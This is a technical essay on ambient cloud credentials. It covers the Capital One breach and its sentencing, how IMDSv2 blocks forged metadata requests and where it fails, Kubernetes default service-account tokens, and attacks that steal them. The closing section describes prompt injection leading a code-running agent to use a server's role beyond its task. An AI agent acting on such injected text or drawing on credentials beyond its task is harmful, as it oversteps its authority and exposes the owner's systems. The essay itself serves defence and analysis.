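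The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), looked only at the bank's conduct and fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. The OCC (2020) imposed the penalty because the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving major systems to the cloud and had been slow to correct the problems. It gave Capital One credit for notifying customers and making repairs. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) refers to "unsafe or unsound practices", and Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020) lists weaknesses in network security and data-loss controls among the findings. The bank agreed to improve its controls without admitting or denying the findings.

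The OCC traced the failures back to 2015 and found that the bank's internal audit had missed "numerous weaknesses" in its cloud operations, according to Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020). In *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, Neto, Madnick and colleagues (2020) asked why so much security spending and so many compliance standards had not prevented data breaches. The audit's failure to find those weaknesses is part of the answer at Capital One.

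Customers sued both companies. Capital One faced dozens of lawsuits and reported spending more than $100 million on clean-up and response, according to ORX News.

### The criminal case

Thompson went on trial in Seattle in June 2022. After seven days of trial and ten hours of deliberation, the jury convicted her on seven of ten federal charges, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. One was for wire fraud and six were for computer fraud and abuse. The jury did not convict her of aggravated identity theft.

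The wire fraud charge depended partly on the prosecutors' claim in the indictment that Thompson, by using stolen credentials, had implicitly presented her commands as coming from users with permission to send them. The storage service could verify that a request carried the role's valid signature, but the signature did not identify the person who sent it.

In October 2022, Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had spent in custody and five years of probation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former hacker sentenced for stealing computer power to mine cryptocurrency*). Three of the five years were to be in home detention. The sentencing guidelines recommended 168 to 210 months in prison, and prosecutors had asked for 84 months. At a separate hearing, Lasnik ordered her to pay more than $40 million in restitution.

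Prosecutors appealed, and in March 2025 the Ninth Circuit set the sentence aside, two to one. The majority held that Lasnik had given too much weight to Thompson's personal history and too little to deterring others. It also rejected his finding that she had not acted maliciously, pointing out that she had targeted customers whose security she judged inadequate, encouraged others to do the same and blamed her victims for the thefts. Judge Jennifer Sung dissented, arguing that the majority had improperly substituted its own judgement for the trial judge's.

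The case returned to Lasnik, who again declined to send Thompson to prison. According to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, he admitted he had done a "poor job of articulating the reasons" the first time and accepted the appeal court's point about deterrence. He concluded that other factors outweighed deterrence, including her mental health, her conduct during three years of supervision and doubts about the medical care she would receive in prison as a transgender woman. The new sentence was time served, five years of supervised release, three of them in home confinement, and 250 hours of community service. Lasnik left the restitution order at $40.7 million.

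## What IMDSv2 checks and what it cannot check

Amazon released IMDSv2 in November 2019. To get a role's credentials from it, a program must first request a session token and then include that token in every later request. An outsider who tricks a server into fetching an address can rarely make the server do both. Code that an agent runs on the machine can easily do both, so IMDSv2 does not stop it from getting the credentials.

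### One measure for each kind of mistake

Every web request has a method, which specifies the action requested. Browsers use GET to load pages, and IMDSv1 requires only GET requests. PUT sends data to be stored at an address, and ordinary websites seldom use it. Under IMDSv2, a program first sends a PUT request stating how long the session should last, up to six hours, and the service returns a secret token. The program then adds the token as a header to the same two GET requests that IMDSv1 accepts, and receives the same credentials.

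AWS's announcement, *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, compares the IMDSv2 session token to a password that the software gets for itself. IMDSv2 does not store the token, and a later request cannot retrieve it. A program can open any number of sessions, but each token works only from the instance where its session began.

The PUT request is meant mainly to stop attacks through web application firewalls that forward outsiders' requests to internal addresses, as Capital One's probably did. These firewalls usually pass on every header they receive and add none, so that the websites behind them need no changes. Requiring a fixed header would therefore not stop an attacker, who could send it through the firewall. AWS examined third-party products and their misconfigurations to find something they would block, and found that the vast majority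 did not let PUT requests through.

A reverse proxy, which passes requests for a website to the servers behind it, normally adds an `X-Forwarded-For` header. IMDSv2 rejects requests that contain this header, as Google Cloud and Azure do, so it normally blocks requests from a misconfigured reverse proxy even if the proxy forwards PUT.

If an SSRF flaw lets an attacker control only the address, the application sends a GET request, which cannot open a session. The fixed header on Google Cloud and Azure also stops such an attacker, but AWS found many flaws that let an attacker set headers as well. AWS calls its combination of a PUT request and a token header "always strictly more effective than requiring only a static header". This is correct because IMDSv2 requires an attacker to set headers and also to send a PUT request, which an attacker who can set headers may be unable to do.

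The hop limit deals with machines that forward raw network traffic, such as a server misconfigured as an open router. Every network packet carries a counter. Each device that forwards the packet subtracts one from the counter and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. The counter often starts at 64, but by default IMDSv2 sends the token in a packet whose counter starts at 1. A program on the instance receives the packet because no device has forwarded it. If the instance tries to forward the packet to another computer, the counter reaches zero and the instance discards the packet with the token in it.

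### A label on the credentials

Both versions can run on one machine, so AWS also labels each set of credentials with a value called `ec2:RoleDelivery`, which is 1.0 if the program obtained them through version 1 and 2.0 if through version 2. Permission policies can test this value, so the log server's owner could add a rule to the summaries bucket that refuses credentials with a value below 2.0. A thief who forged a version 1 request would still receive credentials, but could not use them to access the bucket.

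The same condition can apply to a single role or to a whole organisation. Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* (2023) includes a policy that denies every action to credentials obtained through version 1. This also locks out any program that still uses version 1, so AWS suggests restricting a bucket only after all the software that uses the bucket has moved to version 2.

The label also appears in CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services. An AWS guide for investigators includes a log entry from an attack in which someone used a server's role to try to create a user called "adm1n", and it treats the value 1.0 in that entry as a sign of SSRF. This is a reasonable lead but not proof, because a program on the machine can also use version 1. The label records how the credentials were delivered, not which program requested them. A malicious program that uses version 2 gets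 credentials marked 2.0, just as the log program does.

### Proxies that forward everything

IMDSv2's protection against misconfigured proxies relies on the proxy blocking a method or header that IMDSv2 requires, or adding a header that it rejects. If a firewall program on the log server forwarded every method and header unchanged and added none, an outsider could open a session through it, read the token in the reply and send it back with the next request.

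The remaining measures would not help. The requests would have no `X-Forwarded-For` header, so the service would not reject them on that basis. The hop limit would not stop the token, because the firewall program receives the packet on the machine itself and sends its contents onward in a new packet. The requests would also come from the right instance, since the firewall runs there.

AWS accepts that such proxies exist but says that open firewalls "very rarely support" PUT requests. Its announcement gives no counts and does not list the products AWS examined, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The claim is more plausible for firewalls in front of ordinary websites than for those in front of services that other programs call. Amazon's file storage, for example, uses PUT for uploads, and a firewall that protects a similar service has to let PUT through.

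Amazon could have avoided relying on proxies by delivering credentials in a private file, which a forged web request could not read. But existing programs got their credentials from the metadata address, and they could keep doing so under IMDSv2 after an update to Amazon's software libraries.

### Five callers

The table shows what happens when different callers request the credentials of a machine that has a role and no extra firewall rules. The last column assumes that the owner has turned off version 1.

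| Caller | Version 1 | Version 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Forged request; attacker controls only the address | Gets the credentials | Refused, because a GET request cannot open a session |
| Forged request; attacker also controls the headers | Gets the credentials | Refused, unless the attacker can also choose the method and read the token |
| Proxy on the machine that forwards every method and header and adds none | Gets the credentials | Gets the credentials |
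| Program in a container one hop away | Gets the credentials | Blocked at a hop limit of 1; gets the credentials at 2 or more |
| Shell on the machine | Gets the credentials | Gets the credentials |

If the owner leaves both versions on, the middle column applies to every caller, because an attacker can use version 1. Supporting version 2 therefore adds little security unless the owner also turns off version 1.

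Whether a container can get the token depends on how the machine connects it to the network. Commonly, the machine forwards traffic between the container and the outside, which uses one hop, so with a hop limit of 1 the token never reaches the container. A container that shares the machine's own network connection adds no hop and gets the token like any other local program.

Many owners raise the hop limit because programs in their containers need metadata. AWS advises a limit of 2 on machines that host containers. Amazon Linux 2023 has that limit by default, and Datadog Security Labs point out that this lets containers reach the service. Amazon Linux 2023 therefore protects well against forged requests, but programs in its containers can still use the machine's role.

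IMDSv2 tests whether a requester can choose a request's method and headers, read the reply and use it in the next request. An attacker who forges a request through the server usually can't do all of this, because they control only part of what the server can do. Local code passes the test because a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a script or a compiled program can do all of it.

The service gives a session token to any local program that requests one, so the role's authority is still ambient for everything on the machine.

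That includes a code-running agent on the log server. If it runs Amazon's command-line tool, the tool opens the session automatically, even if neither the agent nor the engineer knows that IMDSv2 exists. Like SSRF, prompt injection can let an outsider cause a server to send a request, but the outsider can also have the agent write code that chooses its own method and headers. IMDSv2 cannot distinguish that code from the software the owner installed.

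Some engineers still considered the underlying arrangement dangerous. Colin Percival, who maintains FreeBSD for EC2, had earlier called the combination of roles and the metadata service "EC2's most dangerous feature". In January 2020, two months after IMDSv2 appeared, he described that combination in *Locking down the Instance Metadata Service* as a trap that had caught several companies. He released imds-filterd, a free program that filters metadata requests on the machine itself.

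### From optional to default

AWS launched IMDSv2 with both versions switched on. It called version 1 "fully secure" and promised to keep supporting it, so existing software continued to work, but each existing server remained as exposed as before until its owner turned version 1 off on that machine.

AWS has moved its defaults toward version 2 in stages. In late 2022, it let publishers of machine images, the templates from which instances start, mark them as requiring version 2. AWS marked Amazon Linux 2023 this way when it released it in March 2023. From November 2023, instances that customers launched through the quick-start option in Amazon's web console accepted only version 2, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023). In March 2024, AWS added a setting that makes version 2 the default for all new instances in an account (AWS, 2024). Customers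 have to turn it on separately in each of AWS's geographical regions.

AWS also said in 2023 that instance types it released from mid-2024 would accept only version 2 by default, though customers could switch version 1 back on. But according to AWS's current guide, *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, an instance still accepts both versions if nobody has chosen one at launch, in the account's settings or in the image. A customer who starts an old image with an old script may therefore still get an instance that accepts version 1.

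Settings at launch override the account's settings, which override the image's. If a company's old launch template explicitly allows version 1, instances launched from it will still allow version 1 even after the account is set to require version 2 by default. AWS now offers a stricter control that enforces version 2 across an account, so that any attempt to launch an instance with version 1 enabled fails, as AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* explains. Enforcement does not affect instances that already run with version 1 enabled.

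An image marked as requiring version 2 sets the hop limit to 2, but an account-wide limit of 1 overrides it. An administrator can use this to cut off containers on new machines from the metadata service without rebuilding any images, as long as no launch setting specifies a higher limit. Programs in those containers that rely on the machine's role would then stop working.

### How many machines refuse version 1

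About half of EC2 instances required IMDSv2 in 2025, according to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025). The share was about 7% in September 2022, and Datadog Security Labs put it at 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. The 2025 figure is Datadog's latest, because its 2026 study did not repeat the measurement.

Datadog calculates these figures from the settings of machines that belong to thousands of its customers. It counts machines whose settings refuse version 1, even if no program on them uses the metadata service. Companies that pay for cloud monitoring may be more careful than others, in which case the true share across Amazon's cloud would be lower. Machines that still accept version 1 are not necessarily easy to attack, because an attacker also needs a flaw to exploit and a role whose credentials are worth stealing.

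Datadog's 2024 study, which used data collected in September of that year, found that 42% of running instances launched in the previous two weeks required version 2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. One would expect this difference from changes that apply only to new instances. Among companies, 22% did not require version 2 on any instance, and 23% required it on all of them. The average company required it on 47% of its instances, compared with 32% for all instances counted together, which suggests that companies with many instances required it on a smaller share of them.

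Most of the remaining instances probably did not need version 1. Datadog found in CloudTrail logs that 70% of instances had used only version 2 during the previous two weeks. Only 32% required version 2, so at least 38% of all instances left version 1 open although their logs showed no use of it. Datadog concluded that owners could have disabled version 1 "with no functional impact".

CloudTrail gives incomplete evidence that turning off version 1 will break nothing. It shows which version delivered the credentials behind a request to an AWS service, but it would not show a program that used version 1 only to look up its region, or a job that runs once a month. Amazon separately counts version 1 calls on each instance, and an owner who waits for that count to stay at zero has better evidence.

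Houston Hopkins, a cloud security specialist quoted in the 2024 study, expected adoption to level off soon. Instead, it rose faster than before, and a year later it had reached about half. But Tafani-Dereeper still warned in 2025 that new instances often accept both versions by default. The new defaults also don't apply to long-running machines, which are the slowest to change.

### Attacks that still look for version 1

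Attackers have continued to look for machines that answer version 1. *Old Services, New Tricks* (Schondorfer, Zaveri and colleagues, 2022) describes a group that the security firm Mandiant calls UNC2903. In June 2021, the group searched for outdated copies of Adminer, a web page for managing databases. Adminer lets a visitor choose which database server it connects to. The group chose its own server, which redirected Adminer to the metadata address. Adminer then displayed the role's credentials in an error message.

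The group's computers scanned more than 2,100 addresses in late June, and the group stole data from at least one victim. In an attack that Mandiant reconstructed, the intruders reached the metadata service three hours and fifteen minutes after their first access. Mandiant then repeated the attack on a test server. When version 2 was required, the server returned an error instead of credentials. With version 1, the attack worked, and Amazon's threat-detection service raised an alert only after the test data had been copied out of the bucket. An alert that late could help an owner investigate the theft but not prevent it.

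More recent reports describe attempts, and the number of successes is unknown. The security company F5 (2025) recorded a burst of forged requests for EC2 credentials in March 2025, mostly between the 15th and 25th. The requests tried six common names for the URL parameter that tells a site what to fetch. F5 concluded that one actor was responsible because every source chose among these names at random in the same way. F5's data came from sensors that log incoming traffic, so it doesn't show whether any real server gave up its credentials.

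F5 recommends version 2 and says that it "fully mitigates" exposure through SSRF because such flaws do not generally let an attacker set headers. Amazon's analysis found many that do, and Amazon claims only that version 2 stops the vast majority of SSRF flaws from being exploited.

The attempts have continued, and on 19 August 2026 *Simple Scans for Cloud Metadata Service* (Ullrich, 2026) reported a widespread scan that sent websites a plain request for the same credentials. The scan did not seem to target a known flaw in any particular software. Such a scan takes little effort to run, but it can succeed only against a site that fetches URLs for visitors and runs on a machine that still answers IMDSv1 requests.

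*IMDS Abused*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a real attack that IMDSv2 stopped. Wiz was looking for programs that suddenly contacted the metadata service for no obvious reason, and it noticed Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. An attacker had given a web service that used Pandoc a document containing an embedded frame, a part of a page that loads its contents from another address. The frame pointed to the metadata service. Loading a frame sends only a GET request, and the machine required IMDSv2, so the attacker got no credentials. The attacker could still use the flaw to reach other internal servers, which IMDSv2 does not protect.

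Attackers who can run code on a machine can query its metadata service directly, without forging a request. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP inserted malicious code into the software that runs Trivy, a security scanner, in automated jobs on GitHub, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The group replaced 76 of the 77 published versions of one component. One version of its script, about 150 lines long, used each machine's metadata service to search for Amazon, Google and Microsoft credentials. Requiring IMDSv2 might stop a script that makes only IMDSv1 requests, but its writer could get past the check by adding a token request.

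## The service-account token that Kubernetes mounts by default

By default, Kubernetes puts an access token in a file inside each container. A forged web request usually cannot read a file, so the token is safer than IMDSv1 credentials against the kind of attack that Amazon blamed for the Capital One breach. But code running in the container can open the file, which is there even if the container's work has nothing to do with Kubernetes.

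### Pods, nodes and accounts

Suppose the company moves its log program from the EC2 server into Kubernetes. The program now runs in a pod, a group of one or more containers that share storage and a network connection. Kubernetes runs each pod on a node, one of the physical or virtual machines in a cluster. A program called the kubelet starts and manages the containers on each node. People and programs control the cluster by sending requests to its API server. For example, a request can create a pod or read a Secret, an object that stores a password or key.

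Each pod acts under a service account, which is Kubernetes' form of workload identity. (Google Cloud also calls its machine accounts "service accounts", but the two are separate.) To give an account permissions, an administrator writes a role, which lists permitted actions on types of resources, and then a role binding, which grants the role to the account. A role binding applies within one namespace, a named section of the cluster that might belong to one team, while a cluster role binding applies across the whole cluster.

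A binding can easily grant more than a program needs. *Take Over the Whole Cluster*, by Yang, Shen and colleagues, describes an example in KubeVirt, an application that manages virtual machines inside a cluster. One KubeVirt component needs a few Secrets from its own namespace, but a cluster role binding let it list every Secret in the cluster. If those Secrets included the cluster administrator's token, the component could read it.

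### What an unconfigured pod receives

Kubernetes creates a service account called `default` in every namespace. When someone creates a pod, a part of the API server called the service account admission controller edits the pod's specification before anything runs. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* describes the steps:

1. If the specification does not name an account, the controller fills in `default`.
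2. It rejects the pod if the account does not exist.
3. Unless the account or the pod opts out, it adds a volume (a folder that Kubernetes supplies) containing a token, and mounts it in every container.

In a Linux container, the folder appears at `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount`. It holds the token, a certificate file that programs can use to check that they have reached the real API server, and a file containing the namespace's name. The kubelet gets the token from the API server and keeps the token file up to date.

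The log program needs none of this, because it never contacts the API server. Nobody decided that it should have a Kubernetes credential.

Every user account in the container can often read the token file. Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* (2019), the design document for today's tokens, calls this "not ideal" because file permissions are among the oldest and best-tested ways to separate users on Unix. It proposes narrower permissions when the pod's specification sets a shared group for its files or makes all the containers run as the same user. Otherwise, every account can still read the file, because a stricter rule might break existing programs. Even with the narrower permissions, any program running as the permitted user can read the token, including every command run by an agent started under that user.

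As with cloud credentials, the authority is ambient at the step where a program obtains the token, because running in the pod is enough to get it.

### The claims in a token

The token is a JSON Web Token, a short record that the cluster signs with a private key. The signature prevents anyone from altering the record unnoticed but does not hide its contents, which ordinary decoding tools can display. Kubernetes prints a sample whose fields, called claims, are as follows:

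- `iss` (issuer) is a web address that identifies the cluster.
- `sub` (subject) is `system:serviceaccount:my-namespace:my-serviceaccount`, which gives the account and its namespace.
- `aud` (audience) lists the services that should accept the token. The sample gives an outside address, whereas a default-mounted token gives the API server.
- `iat`, `nbf` and `exp` are the times of issue, earliest use and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. The sample dates from 12:54 UTC on 22 October 2024 and expires 3,600 seconds later.
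- `jti` is an identifier for this particular token.
- `kubernetes.io` contains the names of the namespace, node, pod and service account, with a unique identifier for each of the last three.

The token contains the pod's unique identifier, so if someone deletes the pod and creates another with the same name, the API server still rejects the old pod's token. The token also includes the node's details, but the API server does not check them in the same way. It includes them only to save other software from looking them up.

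The token's claims don't list permissions. The API server checks each request against the role bindings in force when it arrives, so a new binding for a service account immediately expands the access that every existing token for that account grants, without a pod restart.

The sample also has no claim tying the token to a cryptographic key. KEP-1205 mentions key binding as an eventual goal, but the default token is still a bearer token.

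### From permanent tokens to bound tokens

Kubernetes used to mount a simpler token, and its proposal KEP-1205 lists three security faults in it. The token had no audience, so any service that received one could use it to impersonate the sender elsewhere. It never expired, so it worked for as long as the service account existed. And Kubernetes stored it in a Secret, so any program that could read the account's Secrets was at least as powerful as the account.

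The replacement, which became standard in version 1.22, is called a bound token because it has three limits. Services not named in its audience claim should reject it. It expires after a set time. It is also tied to an object, normally the pod, and stops working soon after that object is deleted. The API server issues these tokens on request instead of storing them in Secrets.

By default, the kubelet requests a token that lasts about an hour. It starts trying to renew a token after 80 percent of its lifetime or after 24 hours, whichever comes first, so a one-hour token is replaced about every 48 minutes. The kubelet writes the new token to the same file, and the program has to read the file again to get it.

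Kubernetes stopped creating permanent tokens automatically in version 1.24, a change set out in *KEP-2799*, but an administrator can still create one. Newer versions mark any of those automatically created tokens as invalid after a year without use and delete it if it stays unused for another year.

Someone with permission can also request a bound token that lasts almost as long. Red Hat's *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration*, a feature request for OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes, gives the default maximum lifetime as 2³² seconds, about 136 years. It adds that administrators cannot track these tokens because the cluster does not store them. Such tokens must be requested deliberately, so they do not affect the token in an ordinary pod.

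### The one-year extension

Many programs read the old token once, when they started, and kept it in memory. With a real one-hour limit, they would have begun to fail an hour after an upgrade. The authors of KEP-1205 therefore added a temporary exception, which works as follows:

1. The admission controller asks for an unusual lifetime, which is now 3,607 seconds, or seven seconds more than an hour.
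2. The API server recognises a request for this exact lifetime and issues a token that it will accept for up to a year.
3. It tells the kubelet that the token lasts only 3,607 seconds, so the kubelet still renews it on the hourly schedule.
4. It records the intended expiry time in the token, so that it can count and log any later use.

The kubelet renews the token every 48 minutes, but the old token keeps working, so renewal does little to limit the damage from theft. A thief who copies the file once may have a credential for many months.

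The exception is still on by default in Kubernetes 1.35, according to its reference pages, which also note that it overrides the administrator's maximum token lifetime. Gardener, a system for managing many clusters, also leaves it on by default. Alibaba Cloud's *Resolve ServiceAccount token expiration issues in Kubernetes 1.22+*, updated in February 2026, tells customers that their tokens are valid for one year. It warns that programs built with old versions of the Go client library do not reload the token file and may fail when that year ends.

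In an audit check for Kubernetes clusters, Tenable recommends turning the extension off because a stolen token could otherwise work for a long time. An administrator can first look in the API server's logs and metrics for programs that still present tokens past their intended expiry. If none appear over a reasonable period, the cluster probably doesn't need the extension.

A token can last up to a year, but it stops working sooner if its pod is deleted. The API server rejects it starting 60 seconds after the pod's scheduled deletion time. A company that releases a new version of its log program every day replaces the pod every day, so a stolen token would rarely last longer than a day. If the pod runs undisturbed for months, the token can keep working that long too. Kubernetes has no specific mechanism for revoking a token, so the way to cancel one early is to delete its pod.

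An outside service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time, without querying the API server, continues to accept a deleted pod's token until it expires.

### Whether the default account can do anything

The `default` account has almost no permissions, which limits what an attacker can do with its token. Nirmata's *Disable Automount SA Token* notes that by default a pod "doesn't have permission (via authorization) to do much" with its access. Nirmata, which sells tools for enforcing policies on clusters, still recommends removing the token in case an attacker bypasses the permission checks. This is a weak reason, since someone who could bypass those checks might have little need for a token. A better reason is that the account's permissions can change after the pod is running.

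In *Everyone might be a cluster-admin in your Kubernetes cluster*, Geerling describes a tool called spekt8 whose installation instructions told users to apply a file of permission settings, without mentioning that the file made every pod in the `default` namespace a cluster administrator. If the log program ran in that namespace under the `default` account, installing spekt8 would have turned the log program's harmless token into a credential for the whole cluster, without any change to the program's own configuration.

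An administrator can also give the `default` account more permissions without naming it. The API server treats each service account as a member of several groups, including one for all service accounts in its namespace and one for all service accounts in the cluster. A role binding for either group therefore applies to the `default` account too.

Permission to create pods is also more powerful than it looks. *KubeKeeper* (Rostamipoor, Sadeghi and Polychronakis) notes that Kubernetes lets a pod mount any Secret in its namespace. An account that may create pods can therefore create one that mounts a Secret, even if the account can't read Secrets directly. It can also assign a more privileged service account to the new pod. Hardy's compiler had a similar flaw. In both cases, the requester supplies a name and the system opens the resource with its own authority.

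The objection is therefore correct for clusters where nobody has added such bindings, including new ones. But an engineer who relies on it has to keep checking the bindings, because software installed later can make the token powerful without warning.

### Exchanging tokens for cloud credentials

The log program still needs permission to write to its bucket, which is in Amazon's cloud, outside the cluster. Kubernetes tokens now follow OpenID Connect, a common standard for proving identity to outside services, so programs can use such services without a stored password or key (Kubernetes, 2025). In this arrangement, called identity federation, the administrator registers the cluster with the cloud as a trusted issuer and specifies which service account may use which cloud role. The program sends its Kubernetes token to the cloud, which verifies the signature with the cluster's public keys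 and checks the issuer, audience and subject. If these checks pass, the cloud returns temporary credentials for the role.

The default-mounted token should fail this check because its audience is the API server. For federation, the pod needs a second token, stored in a separate file, with the cloud as its audience. On AWS, this is the web identity token in the default credential chain. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, also offers a newer method called EKS Pod Identity, which Trend Micro describes as an alternative and complement to exchanging service-account tokens.

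Federation improves on giving every pod on a machine the machine's role, because each service account can have its own role. But the cloud identifies only the account, so any code in the log pod that can read the second token can exchange it for permission to write to the bucket. And if an administrator connects a cloud role to a namespace's `default` account, any pod in that namespace that doesn't specify another account can use the role's permissions.

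Attackers already use this route. Unit 42 says intruders commonly take a service-account token from a container, test what the API server lets it do, and then move on to more valuable programs or cloud services. One example began with React2Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2025 that let attackers run code inside application containers. Within two days, they were using it against cloud services. They collected tokens, queried the API server and reached cloud accounts, where they installed backdoors and mined cryptocurrency, according to VPN Central's *Hackers are using Kubernetes misconfigurations to move from containers into cloud accounts*.

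VPN Central reports that Unit 42 also found activity that suggested token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. The figure does not show how many of the suspected stolen tokens had useful permissions.

### The node's own credentials

Code in a pod may be able to get cloud credentials without any Kubernetes token. On EKS, a node is usually an EC2 instance with its own role, which the kubelet and other system programs use. Every pod on the node that can reach the node's metadata service can get credentials for that same role, whatever the pod's service account allows.

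Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* warns that requiring IMDSv2 is not enough to prevent this theft, and advises owners to also set the hop limit to 1. As a second layer, it recommends blocking the metadata address with a network policy, a Kubernetes rule about which addresses a pod may contact. If the metadata service is still reachable, the log program can use the node's role in addition to its own, even when the company has given each service account a narrow cloud role.

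Nodes can also hold a shared credential for downloading container images from private registries. Traditionally, either the cluster keeps a long-lived password for this in a Secret, or the node keeps a credential that any pod on it can access. In May 2025, Kubernetes introduced an experimental feature that lets the kubelet use a token for the pod's own service account instead. By version 1.35, the feature was on by default but still in beta.

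### How often service accounts have too much power

Three research teams have examined the permissions that applications request when installed in a cluster. Two of them studied projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and many related programs. In 2023, Yang and colleagues looked for permissions that would let an attacker who already controlled one node take over the whole cluster. Gu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *EPScan*, assumed a weaker attacker, who controls only one pod. They analysed each pod's programs to find which resources those programs use, and compared the results with the permissions in the pod's configuration. Rostamipoor and colleagues scanned configuration files for permissions that could expose Secrets.

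| Study | Applications examined | Attacker or permission considered | Applications with excessive permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 153 | Attacker controls a node | 51 (33%) |
| Gu and colleagues | 108 | Attacker controls a pod | 50 (46%) |
| Rostamipoor and colleagues | 498 | Permission gives access to Secrets | 202 (41%) |

The percentages measure different things, so they do not show that the problem grew after 2023. Gu and colleagues offer the best evidence that permissions were unnecessary, because they checked what the programs do. They found exploitable excess permissions in 106 pods and report a precision of 94.6%, so about one finding in 18 was a false alarm. A scan of configuration files shows less directly what a program needs, so some of the permissions Rostamipoor and colleagues counted may have had a purpose.

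Maintainers acted on the findings. Yang and colleagues' work led to eight entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, and Gu and colleagues' work led to nine. Yang and colleagues also found risky applications in the managed Kubernetes services of all four large cloud companies they tested: three each at Google and Amazon, two at Microsoft and nine at Alibaba.

In KubeVirt, two excessive permissions together gave an attacker on one node an easier way to take over the whole cluster than either would have alone. Besides the component that could list every Secret, KubeVirt has one that runs on every node and could modify all the other nodes. The attacker could use the second component's permission to make the cluster move the first component to the compromised node, then use the first component's token to read the Secrets.

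A review of popular Kubernetes platforms by Prisma Cloud, a cloud security product, found that every node held privileged credentials in 62.5% of the platforms, and that a single container escape was enough to take over the cluster in half of the platforms. More recently, *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) compared errors across types of Kubernetes object and found the most severe ones among service accounts, roles and role bindings.

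These figures describe accounts that software makers set up for their own applications, many of which need to contact the API server. They do not show how often `default` accounts have gained extra permissions, and Geerling's example proves only that it happens. The measured risk for an ordinary pod like the log program's is therefore indirect, because its own token may be weak but another pod on the same node may have a more powerful one.

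### Turning the default off

The field `automountServiceAccountToken` controls whether Kubernetes mounts the token. An owner can set it to `false` on a service account, which covers the pods that use the account, or in a single pod's specification. If both set the field, the pod's value takes precedence, so the pod's author can turn mounting back on.

The admission controller acts only when someone creates a pod, so if the company changes the setting on an account, pods already running keep their tokens until the company replaces them. Each new namespace also has its own `default` account with the field unset. The administrator has to change each of these accounts or use a tool such as Kyverno to require the setting across the cluster. Because an unset field has the same effect as `true`, an audit has to find every account and pod not set to `false`. A check published by Trend Micro lists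 only those set to `false`, so the administrator has to identify the others by elimination.

Kubernetes most likely still mounts the token by default to preserve compatibility. KEP-1205 takes the practice as given, describing it as "on by default and thus widely deployed". It extended tokens from an hour to a year and left the file readable by every user so that existing programs would keep working. Removing the file would be a much bigger change, because programs that use the API server expect to find a token at the standard path. AWS handled a similar problem by changing the IMDS defaults only for new machines. That would work less well for Kubernetes, since people install old applications in new clusters, and those applications' configuration files often rely on the token without explicitly enabling the mount.

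In August 2026, Kubernetes (2026) declared pod certificates, its newest form of identity, stable in version 1.37. They have been optional from the start. A pod receives a private key and a certificate only if its specification requests them and names a signer, the component that issues the certificate. Pod certificates do not replace service-account tokens, which Kubernetes still mounts by default.

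The log program never uses the token, so it would work just as well with mounting turned off. If another container in the pod needed access to the API server, the owner could turn off the default and explicitly mount a token in that container alone.

Turning off the default mount removes only the token file that the admission controller would have added. As Baeldung explains, the pod can still contact the API server, and its author can supply credentials another way, such as through a Secret. A second token for identity federation also stays, because the pod's specification requests it separately. The pod also keeps any route it had to the node's metadata service. If a company turns off mounting but leaves the metadata address open, it has removed a token that could probably do very little, and every pod on the node may still have access to a cloud role that can do much more.

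## Why an agent that runs code inherits these credentials

An agent working on the log server can use the server's role without breaking into anything. The argument that it inherits this authority has four premises:

1. The environment gives the workload's credentials to any process inside it.
2. The agent's code is such a process.
3. The credentials permit more than the agent's task needs.
4. The resource that receives a request cannot tell the agent's request from the workload's own.

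If all four are true, anyone who can determine what code the agent runs can use authority that nobody meant to grant for the task. On the log server, that could be the engineer who made the request or a stranger who left a line in the web logs.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes coding agents as Hardy described the compiler, as programs with two masters. One is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever outside file or tool description it last retrieved. The agent's shell commands, inherited credentials and network traffic all run under "a single ambient principal", so a request does not show which master the agent is serving.

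The premises describe common defaults, and each is false in some deployments.

### Where the code runs

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) examined five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials and identified four classes of failure. The first is credentials that the agent, the programs it starts and any other code on the machine can all read, and that work from anywhere. The credentials for an EC2 role fit this description, as does the token that Kubernetes mounts in a pod. An agent running in either environment has the same access as an intruder who can run code there, although the owner chose to run the agent.

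But an owner can choose an environment that does not hand out credentials this way. *AWS Serverless Infrastructure from WebAssembly Components* (2026) describes a runtime for small cloud programs whose components have no network connections of their own and cannot access environment variables. In the paper's tests, every step of the usual route to unplanned access failed, from fetching credentials to calling an Amazon service. A component can reach a bucket only through a function that the runtime passes to it, so the function is a capability in Miller and colleagues' sense. An agent that has to install packages and run shell commands would be hard to fit into such a runtime.

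An agent that runs code in an ordinary sandbox may be unable to reach these credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested an agent sandbox by requesting credentials from Google's metadata server and from IMDSv1. Both requests timed out after six seconds. According to the paper, the timeouts show only that the addresses were unreachable during that run and do not prove that the sandbox isolates the agent from them.

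The second premise depends on where the agent's commands run. The model often runs on its maker's computers and only returns text, so its location matters little. If the surrounding software sends each command to a separate machine with no role attached, those commands can't reach the log server's credentials. Some agents run no code and can only choose from a fixed list of tools.

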